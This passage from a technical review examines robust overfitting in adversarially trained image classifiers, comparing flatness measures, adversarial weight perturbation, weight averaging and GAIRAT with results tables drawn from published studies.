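Most of the variation in the table also comes from overfitting. With early stopping, and excluding the network with extra data, robust accuracy ranges only from 43.1% to 46.6%. Stutz and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Flatness is clearly associated with less overfitting, but the table is much weaker evidence that flatness raises the best robustness a method can reach.

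They also measured eight networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and found them flatter and more robust than their own. Among the eight, however, flatter networks tended to be less robust. The network with the lowest robust loss, 1.02, had the highest average-case value, 0.70, and the one with the highest robust loss, 1.98, had the lowest, 0.08. The latter network classified 85% of clean images correctly but had a clean loss of 1.84, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% for the correct class, so its flatness probably reflects low confidence. Eight networks with different architectures are weak evidence for either relationship.

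### Whether AWP stops robust overfitting

Stutz and colleagues contradict themselves on this point. Their introduction describes AWP as reducing robust overfitting without avoiding it, while a figure caption lists AWP among the methods that avoid it altogether. Their measurements show that the answer depends on the size of the weight perturbation:

| Limit on the weight perturbation | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Robust accuracy, end | Drop in points |
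|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 37.2% | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 45.4% | 41.3% | 4.1 |
| 0.005 | 46.7% | 45.0% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 46.4% | 45.7% | 0.7 |

At the usual limit of 0.01, AWP nearly eliminates the overfitting. The robust loss is 1.31 at the end of training and 1.30 with early stopping, though accuracy under PGD still drops by 1.8 points. At 0.001, AWP only halves the drop.

The network trained at 0.001 is also a counterexample to the simplest explanation of why AWP works. Its final robust accuracy was four points higher than that of plain adversarial training, but it was sharper by both measures, with an average-case sharpness of 1.44 and a worst-case sharpness of 13.82.

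### A study of 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested flatness on a much larger scale. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, combining three architectures with ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. They also varied the number of attack steps, the batch size and the use of AWP, augmentation, extra data and early stopping. Robust generalization gaps under PGD-10 ranged from 0 to 70 points.

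They then computed each measure on the training images and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the networks' ranking by that measure with their ranking by gap. The correlation is 1 if, in every pair of networks, the one with the higher value has the larger gap, and −1 if it always has the smaller gap. If sharper networks tend to generalize worse, the correlation should be clearly positive.

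The correlation was close to zero or negative for most flatness measures. For the rise in loss under a worst-case weight shift, it was −0.07 on clean images and −0.22 on attacked ones. A scale-invariant version gave 0.04 and −0.25. The average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues gave −0.36. One measure, based on how far the weights can shift before accuracy changes drastically, reached 0.59 on attacked images, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to its ability to separate robust from non-robust networks.

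The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they compared flatness with different quantities. Stutz and colleagues used robust loss on test images, whereas Kim and colleagues used the gap between training and test robustness. When Kim and colleagues used test robust accuracy instead, its correlation with the average-case measure was −0.42, so sharper networks tended to be less robust. Their collection also included networks without adversarial training, and a network with no robustness on either training or test images has no gap, however sharp it is. Among networks with a low loss on attacked training images, the correlation between the average-case measure and the gap was −0.15, compared with −0.36 across the whole collection.

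That removes most of the reversal but leaves no positive link. In the subset of networks that fitted their attacked training images well and trained without early stopping, those with flatter clean-loss landscapes tended to have larger gaps.

Cross-entropy on attacked training images was the strongest single predictor of the gap, with a correlation of −0.78. Networks that fitted these images more closely had larger gaps, partly because the gap is calculated from training robustness. The length of the loss gradient with respect to the clean input was a less obvious predictor. Networks with larger input gradients tended to have smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.42 overall and −0.35 among networks with similar training loss. The pattern also held for more than 100 RobustBench networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

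Kim and colleagues found that every measure depended heavily on the training settings. They warn of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled, so they also held one setting fixed at a time. Most flatness measures still did poorly. Their 1,344 networks were all ResNets tested with a fairly weak attack, and the rankings could differ with other architectures or AutoAttack.

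*Position* explains why such instability matters. In ordinary deep learning, modest changes to network size, optimiser or stopping point barely affect generalization, so a measure that captures the cause of generalization should also change little. If it changes a lot, its correlation with generalization is poor evidence of causation. This test is harder to apply to adversarial training, where the generalization gap itself changes greatly with the settings.

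### Flat regions where the network is wrong

More recent work questions whether flatness around a test image means that the image is safe. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a formula for sharpness in the weights $W$ of a network's last layer. For one image with last-layer features $h$ and class probabilities $p_j$, it is

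$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

The sum is 0.5 when two classes have probability 0.5 each, and about 0.02 when one class has probability 0.99. The formula does not use the correct label, so a confident wrong answer can look as flat as a confident right one. In their experiments, gradient attacks often moved images from sharp regions into large flat ones where the network was confidently wrong. They conclude that flatness implies robustness only near the point where one measures it.

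*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the proof of even that local guarantee is flawed because it omits the gradient of the loss. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients for different examples cancel, but each one need not be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two with one label and one with the other. A small input change raised the loss on one of them by more than 210 times the supposed maximum.

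The corrected bound on the rise in loss, for a change $d$ in the features, is

$$\|d\|\,\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{8}D^2\,\|d\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. For very small changes the first term dominates, and it measures slope, which flatness leaves out. In five trained CIFAR-10 networks, Opazo shifted the features by 0.1% of their length and found that the omitted term was typically about 11 times the flatness term.

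Opazo's second objection is that $\|W\|$ can change without affecting the model's probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The layer-wise limits in AWP and in the measures of Stutz and colleagues have the same weakness, because a last layer with a larger norm is allowed a larger perturbation. Subtracting the average class weight vector from each class's weights before computing the norm would remove the ambiguity.

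### Forgetting features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to the features a network learns rather than to the shape of its loss. It distinguishes features specific to one class from cross-class features, such as the wheels that automobiles and trucks share. Wheels help a network rule out birds and ships, but they also raise the score for truck when the correct answer is automobile. Early in training, both kinds of feature reduce the adversarial loss. Later, according to Wei, Guo and Wang, the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying less on shared features, and its robustness on new images falls.

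To test this, they multiplied each last-layer feature by its weight for a class and averaged the results over attacked test images of that class, which gave a vector showing which features support the class. They then added up the positive cosine similarities between the vectors of different classes. On CIFAR-10, this score rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy at the same points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%.

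The score also fell during overfitting on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under $\ell_2$ attacks, and in a vision transformer. It hardly changed at a perturbation limit of 2/255, where there is little overfitting. It also stayed fairly stable under knowledge distillation, which reduces robust overfitting by training the network on another network's probabilities instead of hard labels.

A simple model shows how training could discard useful features. There are three classes, each with one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Every active feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones. Under attack, the correct class's lead over any one rival has

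$$\text{mean } (w_1+w_2)(\mu-2\epsilon), \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sigma\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$$

Raising $w_2$ from 0 to $w_1$ increases the ratio of mean to standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, because the classifier combines two independent signals instead of relying on one. But the training loss depends on the strongest rival, which benefits from a shared feature too. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the loss is smallest at

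$$w_1 = \frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}-2\epsilon}{\lambda}\right)$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, training drops the shared features once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.36, even though they would still improve robust accuracy. Softer labels raise this threshold. But the model has no finite training set, so it describes a mismatch between loss and accuracy rather than overfitting to particular images. It also uses a simpler loss than cross-entropy.

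The similarity score has the same ambiguity that Opazo found in last-layer flatness. Adding one vector to every class's weights can make the classes' features look more alike without changing a prediction. As with flatness, the evidence is also mostly correlational. As a network overfits, its landscape sharpens, it uses shared features less and it fits the attacked training images more closely, all in the same epochs. Distillation cannot isolate shared features either, because it changes the labels and, with them, the network's confidence. Separating these explanations requires experiments that change one factor while holding the others as steady as possible.

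## Controlled experiments on adversarial weight perturbation

Researchers can add AWP to an existing training method without changing anything else, so they can compare the same network trained with and without it. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues made this comparison for five training methods on CIFAR-10, and for plain adversarial training on three datasets. They trained most of their networks for 200 epochs against PGD-10. They ran each experiment five times, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy across runs was at most about 0.4 points.

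### Gains under AutoAttack

The strongest test used wide networks, WRN-34-10 for the first three methods below and WRN-28-10 for the other two. "Pre-training" fine-tunes an already trained network for 50 epochs. RST (robust self-training) adds images with machine-generated labels. The limit $\gamma$ on the weight perturbation was 0.005. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training method | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
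|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 |
| Pre-training | 87.89 | 88.33 | 54.92 | 57.39 |
| RST | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 |

Without extra machine-labelled images, AWP raised robust accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points and hardly changed clean accuracy. With RST, which uses such images, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. The test set has 10,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, and the gain with RST could be due to chance. The extra images already prevent most robust overfitting, so there is probably less left for AWP to reduce.

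The AutoAttack comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Wu and colleagues compared their networks with leaderboard results for published models. In the pre-training row, for example, the clean accuracy of 87.89% comes from one network, but the AutoAttack accuracy of 54.92% seems to come from a published network whose clean accuracy is 87.11% in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Differences in training settings could therefore explain part of the gains. The improvement does not depend on the leaderboard figures, however, because there were also gains under PGD-20 of 2.0, 2.9, 2.1, 4.0 and 1.1 points, in the order of the table.

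Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these results. SPSA, a query-only attack, was less successful than PGD against every network trained with AWP, whereas masking tends to produce the opposite result. In the 2025 retest, the strongest of several newer gradient attacks reduced the published AWP-trained RST network to 60.09% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced it to 60.04%.

### The best checkpoint and the last

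Wu and colleagues also trained PreAct ResNet-18s on three datasets and tested them with PGD-20. The $\ell_\infty$ limit was 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ limit was 128/255. Each cell gives the accuracy without AWP, then with it.

| Dataset and attack | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint | Clean, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.4 → 59.1 | 44.5 → 55.9 | 92.2 → 93.9 |
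| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 66.9 → 72.6 | 65.0 → 67.7 | 93.7 → 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.79 → 55.39 | 44.44 → 54.73 | 85.6 → 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.2 → 72.7 | 65.9 → 72.1 | 89.6 → 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.2 → 30.7 | 20.8 → 30.3 | 56.3 → 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 41.3 → 45.6 | 35.3 → 44.7 | 62.7 → 65.1 |

On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, AWP raised robust accuracy at the last checkpoint by 10.3 points. Early stopping alone recovers 8.4 of those points without extra training, so most of the gain comes from reducing overfitting. For someone who would stop early anyway, the 2.6-point gain at the best checkpoint better measures what AWP adds.

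The results on SVHN show that AWP can improve robustness without reducing overfitting. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the network trained with AWP had higher robust accuracy at both the best and last checkpoints, but its robust accuracy fell by 4.8 points between them, compared with 1.8 points without AWP.

Wu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint on the test set, which flatters both sides of the comparison slightly.

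AWP's gain is smaller under stronger attacks. In Stutz and colleagues' ResNet-18s, AWP raised early-stopped robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 points in Wu and colleagues' wide network. The 1.0-point gain was measured on 1,000 test images, so it could be chance.

A more recent experiment tested AWP against sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but can change those a lot. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that adding AWP to its training method raised a PreAct ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 63.0% to 65.2% against attacks that could change 20 pixels. The final method omits AWP because it requires extra computation.

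Under $\ell_\infty$ training, AWP lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. Some of the robustness gained there may come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy, which TRADES already allows through its factor $\beta$. This tradeoff cannot fully explain AWP's gains, because clean accuracy rose on all three datasets under $\ell_2$ training and barely changed in most of the wide networks.

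### Perturbation size and number of steps

The perturbation size $\gamma$ matters much more than how precisely AWP finds the worst direction. Plain adversarial training and TRADES both improved clearly with $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005, although the best $\gamma$ differed between them. At $\gamma = 0.02$, the loss landscape was flattest and the robust generalization gap was smallest, but the network was hard to train and its robustness fell on both training and test images.

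The paper reports its main CIFAR-10 result, 55.39% and 54.73%, with $\gamma = 0.01$ in one place and $\gamma = 0.005$ in another, so anyone reproducing it has to try both values.

Searching harder for the worst case helped little, whether by taking 5 or 10 ascent steps on the weights or by running two or three rounds of attacks on images and weights. Measuring the perturbation by the sum of absolute weight changes instead of the Euclidean norm also made almost no difference. The benefit may therefore come from the gradient direction itself. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* instead looks for a better rule for when to perturb the weights.

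### Random weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues compared the effects of random and adversarial weight perturbations on a trained network. Random noise noticeably raised the adversarial loss only when its norm was as large as that of the weights, while an adversarial perturbation with 0.5% of the norm of each layer's weights was enough.

They then trained networks with random and adversarial weight perturbations. Random noise with the same norm as the weights made the loss landscape about as flat as AWP did at $\gamma = 0.005$, but that much noise prevented the network from fitting its adversarial training images, and test robustness fell. AWP works better because it flattens the landscape with a perturbation small enough for training to continue normally.

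RAT, a later method that adds random noise to the weights, has had more mixed results. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. On a ResNet-18, RAT's best checkpoint was 1.1 points less robust than plain adversarial training's best, but its last checkpoint was 2.9 points more robust than plain training's last. On a WRN-32-10, RAT was 3.8 points more robust. RAT also uses a Taylor expansion of the loss, so the noise alone may not explain these differences.

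Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared adversarial and random weight perturbation more systematically, but without attacking the inputs. They wanted networks that keep working on analog chips, which store weights imprecisely. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with SAM or with random weight perturbation, then added random noise to the weights at test time, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. The table gives test accuracy for the best training setting at each noise level.

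| Noise at test time | Ordinary training | Random weight perturbation | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

SAM did better than random perturbation with little or no noise, but worse with a lot of noise. People deploy AWP networks with their weights unchanged, so the most relevant comparison is the top row, where random perturbation did not help.

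Training SAM with a larger radius $\rho$ did not help it cope with stronger noise. At $\rho = 0.8$, accuracy fell to 72.3% without noise and 19.0% at the highest noise level. Jacobson and colleagues found that the gradients at the perturbed weights had become very small. They argue that large adversarial steps drive training quickly into a flat region, where it stalls before reaching a low loss. AWP at $\gamma = 0.02$ also has a flat landscape and poor training robustness.

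To address this, they started with no perturbation and increased it during training. At the highest noise level, this raised SAM's accuracy from 53.6% to 60.2% and random perturbation's from 61.4% to 65.3%. A gradual increase might let AWP use larger perturbations too. The perturbation would also be largest late in training, when robust overfitting begins, but these experiments did not include adversarial training.

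### Weight penalties and data augmentation

Wu and colleagues compared AWP with four common remedies for overfitting, using the best settings Rice and colleagues had found. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties discourage large weights, cutout masks a square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives percentage accuracies for PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 attack.

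| Added to adversarial training | Robust to $\ell_\infty$, best | Robust to $\ell_\infty$, last | Clean, best | Robust to $\ell_2$, best | Robust to $\ell_2$, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8 | 44.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| $L_1$ penalty | 52.0 | 48.8 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| $L_2$ penalty (weight decay) | 51.6 | 47.4 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 63.6 |
| Cutout | 52.8 | 50.4 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
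| Mixup | 52.9 | 49.8 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
| AWP | 55.4 | 54.7 | 82.0 | 72.7 | 72.1 |

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, all four remedies reduced overfitting, but none clearly improved the best checkpoint. They also lowered clean accuracy about as much as AWP or more, so sacrificing clean accuracy does not automatically improve robustness. The $\ell_2$ comparison is less fair to the weight penalties because Wu and colleagues reused the $\ell_\infty$ settings. Both penalties scored below plain adversarial training there.

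These competitors are fairly weak, however. In the tests by Stutz and colleagues, the heavier augmentation scheme AutoAugment matched AWP under AutoAttack, both with early stopping and at the end of training. A network trained with a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls, reached 46.4% at both points, the same as AWP's best. The 1,000 test images are too few to distinguish these networks. Other methods can therefore also stop a ResNet-18 from overfitting on CIFAR-10, and a fair test of AWP's extra value would add it to an already well-regularised training run.

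### Weight averaging

Weight averaging is the most direct rival to AWP because researchers credit it with flattening the landscape too, and it needs no extra gradients. The usual version keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar w$, and updates it after every training step:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w$$

Training continues with $w$, and the finished classifier uses $\bar w$. With $\tau = 0.9995$, the average mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so updates, about five epochs of CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128.

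In *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed averaging one network's weights over time as a substitute for an ensemble, a group of networks that classify images together. Ensembles reduce overfitting, but adversarially training several networks takes a very large amount of computation. It is also unclear what to attack, because an attack on one member is too weak against the group and an attack on the group is too weak to train each member. Weight averaging avoids both problems because only one network is trained.

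Weight averaging delays robust overfitting but does not prevent it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), it raised robust accuracy and kept it high for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) shows that the averaged network's robust accuracy also declines after the learning rate drops. The average is updated as the weights change, so it gradually comes to consist of overfitted weights.

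Stutz and colleagues tested AWP and averaging side by side, with these results under AutoAttack:

| Training | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Robust accuracy, end | Average-case rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.4% | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 47.0% | 40.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| AWP | 46.4% | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |

At the end of training, AWP was much better than averaging, and the averaged network was hardly flatter than the plain one. With early stopping, averaging did at least as well as AWP. Someone who keeps the best checkpoint might therefore get most of AWP's benefit from averaging, although the difference between 47.0% and 46.4% is well within the sampling error.

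Liu and colleagues go further and continue training from the averaged weights. After epoch $n$, their method PIAT (parameter interpolation adversarial training) sets the weights to

$$\lambda\, w_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\, w_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

The share of the old weights grows from 55% at epoch 10 to 95% at epoch 180, so the network changes less with each epoch. On a WRN-32-10 under AutoAttack, PIAT raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training from 47.8% to 48.4%, TRADES from 50.4% to 53.7% and MART from 49.6% to 52.8%. The last two gains are slightly larger than AWP's, but PIAT's baselines were weaker, and TRADES with PIAT was only about as robust as TRADES without AWP in Wu and colleagues' table. Liu and colleagues did not include AWP among their baselines, so we can't tell from these gains which method is better.

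Averaging can also help for a reason unrelated to flatness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied the sudden collapse of robustness in training with single-step attacks. In one run, the network's robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while a copy with averaged weights stayed at 44–46%. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness.

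The training loss was almost flat in the direction that destroyed the network's robustness. AWP searches for weight changes that raise the training loss, so with such a weak input attack it could miss this direction. Averaging the weights delayed the damage because the average changes slowly. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs where the network collapsed, the averaged copy collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and never collapsed in the other seven. This result does not directly apply to ordinary robust overfitting, which is more gradual and happens under multi-step attacks.

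### From small images to ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is small enough for researchers to repeat a training run five times and change one setting at a time. They can therefore establish that AWP causes an improvement under those conditions, but not how large the improvement will be elsewhere, because AWP mainly counteracts overfitting, which depends on the number of training images, the size of the network and the length of training.

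*Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared AWP with weight averaging on ImageNet, using two sizes of vision transformer pretrained on a larger set of ordinary images. The paper's own method penalises the trace of the Hessian for the last layer only. The table gives robust accuracy under gradient attacks from AutoAttack, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

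| Network and loss | No addition | Weight averaging | AWP | Last-layer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16, plain | 39.0% | 40.0% | 39.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-L16, plain | 44.1% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B16, TRADES | 39.3% | 39.7% | 38.6% | 41.9% |
| ViT-L16, TRADES | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 48.9% |

AWP made almost no difference with the plain loss. With TRADES, it lowered robust accuracy on the smaller network and raised it on the larger one, but the larger network's clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 68.5%. Weight averaging beat AWP in all four comparisons, and in three of four further comparisons under $\ell_2$ attacks. On CIFAR, where these transformers also trained on generated images, AWP's effect ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.6 points.

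Zifan Wang and colleagues chose the shared settings, such as batch size and training length, to suit plain TRADES, and tuned only the perturbation size for AWP. This puts AWP at some disadvantage, but their own method had the same constraint and still gained between 2.6 and 8.0 points. A penalty on sharpness can therefore help on ImageNet even where AWP does not. The penalty for each image is the squared length of its last-layer features times $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. Training can also reduce this by shrinking the features, so flatness may not fully explain the gain.

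They recommend that research on robust training move beyond CIFAR to larger tasks. Their ImageNet results don't show whether AWP would help a network trained from scratch for a long time. Rice and colleagues saw severe robust overfitting on ImageNet in such a run, so AWP would have far more overfitting to prevent there.

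## Geometry-aware weighting under stronger attacks

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT beats ordinary adversarial training under PGD but loses to it under most attacks that maximise an objective other than cross-entropy. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports these percentage accuracies for a WRN-32-10. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD with five random starts and 40 steps from each.

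| Method | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | Clean, last | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 88.44 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

Each figure is the median of five runs. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.9 points under PGD-20 and 4.3 under PGD+ but lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy. GAIR-FAT improved on ordinary training in every column. From this, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues conjectured that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

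The same paper contained warning signs. When the attack changed from PGD-20 to PGD+, ordinary training lost only 0.7 points, while GAIRAT lost 2.2. The effect was larger on a WRN-34-10, where GAIR-TRADES's lead over TRADES shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4. The evidence that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting was also weaker under PGD+. Between the best and last checkpoints, GAIRAT lost less than ordinary training under PGD-20 (4.1 points against 5.2), but about the same under PGD+ (5.3 against 5.2).

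### Multiplying the logits by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT from its public code, using only the CIFAR-10 training images. They then attacked it with PGD, modified only to multiply the logits by a constant $s$ before the softmax. The constant is used only in the search for adversarial examples, and the network classifies the resulting images without it.

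With $s = 10$, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at the end of training was 43.89%, compared with the published 53.76%. Under PGD+ it was 43.27%, compared with 50.32%.

Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling gives PGD a stronger gradient. A longer gradient alone would not help, because PGD keeps only the sign of each entry. The explanation has to lie in the gradient's direction, which one can follow in four steps:

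1. Scaling changes the probabilities to $q_i = e^{s z_i} / \sum_j e^{s z_j}$.
2. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image becomes

$$s\,(1-q_y)\Big[-\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} r_i\,\nabla_x z_i\Big], \qquad r_i = \frac{e^{s z_i}}{\sum_{j \ne y} e^{s z_j}}$$

3. The factor in front of the bracket is positive, so it has no effect on the signs unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.
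4. What remains is a push that lowers the correct class's logit and raises the wrong ones, with the shares $r_i$ dividing the upward push among the wrong classes. Scaling changes these shares.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, its strongest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. Without scaling, the rival gets 22% of the upward push and the other eight share the rest. With $s = 10$, the rival gets 99.7%. The attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the correct one, so the scaled direction is far more useful.

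Cross-entropy can be close to its value for random guessing even when the prediction is correct. If the correct logit is 1 and the other nine are all 0.9, the correct class has a probability of only 11% but is still the most likely. An attack that maximises cross-entropy may get stuck at such a point.

This is the reverse of the case Croce and Hein described, where dividing an overconfident network's logits helped the attack. Multiplying the logits should help the attack when they lie close together. GAIRAT plausibly produces such logits because it gives almost no weight to an image that withstands all ten PGD steps, so training does little to raise the correct class's logit further above the others for that image. Hitaj and colleagues tested the scale of the logits but not their spread, so this explanation is an inference.

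Their results for other networks are consistent with this. They tried scales from 0.01 to 100, and ordinary adversarial training and FAT both had their lowest accuracy under attack at $s = 1$. At $s = 10$, the attack on FAT was so weak that the network appeared 68.6% robust. If the correct class's logit leads by 12, a tenfold scale increases the lead to 120, which makes the wrong classes' probabilities too small to represent in single precision.

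The rows of their main table mix results from different networks, so the figures within a row are not directly comparable. For ordinary adversarial training, the columns for unscaled attacks repeat the GAIRAT paper's baseline, at 46.73% under PGD-20, while the scaled columns use the public network of Mądry and colleagues, at 52.61%. The apparent rise of six points therefore comes from the change of network. GAIRAT's row has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it combines the published figures with those from a retrained network.

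Hitaj and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT is more vulnerable than ordinary adversarial training, but their results hardly establish this. Croce and Hein had measured 44.0% accuracy for the Mądry network under the full AutoAttack, less than a percentage point above GAIRAT's accuracy under scaled PGD+. Hitaj and colleagues expected AutoAttack to reduce GAIRAT's accuracy further but had not yet run it.

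### AutoAttack and attacks without gradients

Other researchers did run it, because they needed GAIRAT as a baseline for their own methods. Wang and colleagues found that GAIRAT scored 33.4% on a ResNet-18, against 44.9% for ordinary adversarial training. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports figures of 32.6% and 48.6%, and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) reports 32.9% and 47.9%. But all three found GAIRAT three to six points ahead under PGD.

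The deficit is smaller on wide networks but still large. Wang and colleagues measured 40.3% for GAIRAT and 48.5% for ordinary training on a WRN-32-10, and Fakorede and colleagues measured 42.3% and 51.9% on a WRN-34-10. Gao and colleagues report 44.63% for GAIRAT on a wide network, but this is probably a misprint because they report the same accuracy and spread for another attack.

Wang and colleagues also tested AWP, and it still outperformed ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. It scored 47.0% on the ResNet-18, 2.1 points higher, and 53.1% on the wide network, 4.6 points higher.

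Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, reported GAIRAT's results separately for each attack. They used a WRN-34-10 and averaged its weights during training, which may be why their scores for GAIRAT are higher than the others. The last column shows their own method, ARoW.

| Attack | Guided by | GAIRAT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|
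| PGD-20 | Cross-entropy | 67.3% | 58.4% |
| APGD-CE | Cross-entropy | 63.1% | 56.1% |
| APGD-DLR | Gaps between logits | 46.5% | 55.2% |
| FAB | Distance to the boundary | 49.4% | 56.7% |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | 55.2% | 63.5% |

GAIRAT's accuracy under the full ensemble was 46.4%, so APGD-DLR alone found nearly all the adversarial examples. APGD-DLR focuses on the gap between leading classes, much as PGD does when the logits are scaled tenfold. GAIRAT's accuracy is 17 points lower under APGD-DLR than under APGD-CE, which uses the same search with a different loss. For ARoW, the difference is one point.

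Square Attack is weaker than PGD against an ordinary robust network, but it beat PGD by 12 points against GAIRAT. Athalye and colleagues had listed a black-box attack outperforming a gradient-based one as a sign of gradient masking.

Fakorede and colleagues found the same sign with two attacks that have no access to the weights. Their WRN-34-10 trained with GAIRAT classified 57.1% of images correctly under 100-step PGD, but only 52.0% under Square Attack and 52.2% under SPSA. Ordinary adversarial training scored 54.5% under PGD, 60.1% under Square Attack and 61.1% under SPSA. GAIRAT was thus eight to nine points less accurate than ordinary adversarial training against attackers who could only query the model.

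The usual check for a weak attack, running it for more steps, would not have caught this. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues had increased PGD from 10 steps to 100 and found that the results converged. But extra steps on the same cross-entropy loss fail in the same way, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very fine steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

### Whether the training attack is to blame

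In the GAIRAT paper, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues concede that the method does not withstand all attacks equally well. They argue that nobody can expect training against one attack to stop every other, and they suggest including more attacks in training. They report that robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 fell to around 40% under the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which maximises the gap between the strongest wrong class and the correct one. They also report that accuracy fell just as far with ordinary adversarial training, so they attribute the drop to a mismatch between training and testing that all such defences share.

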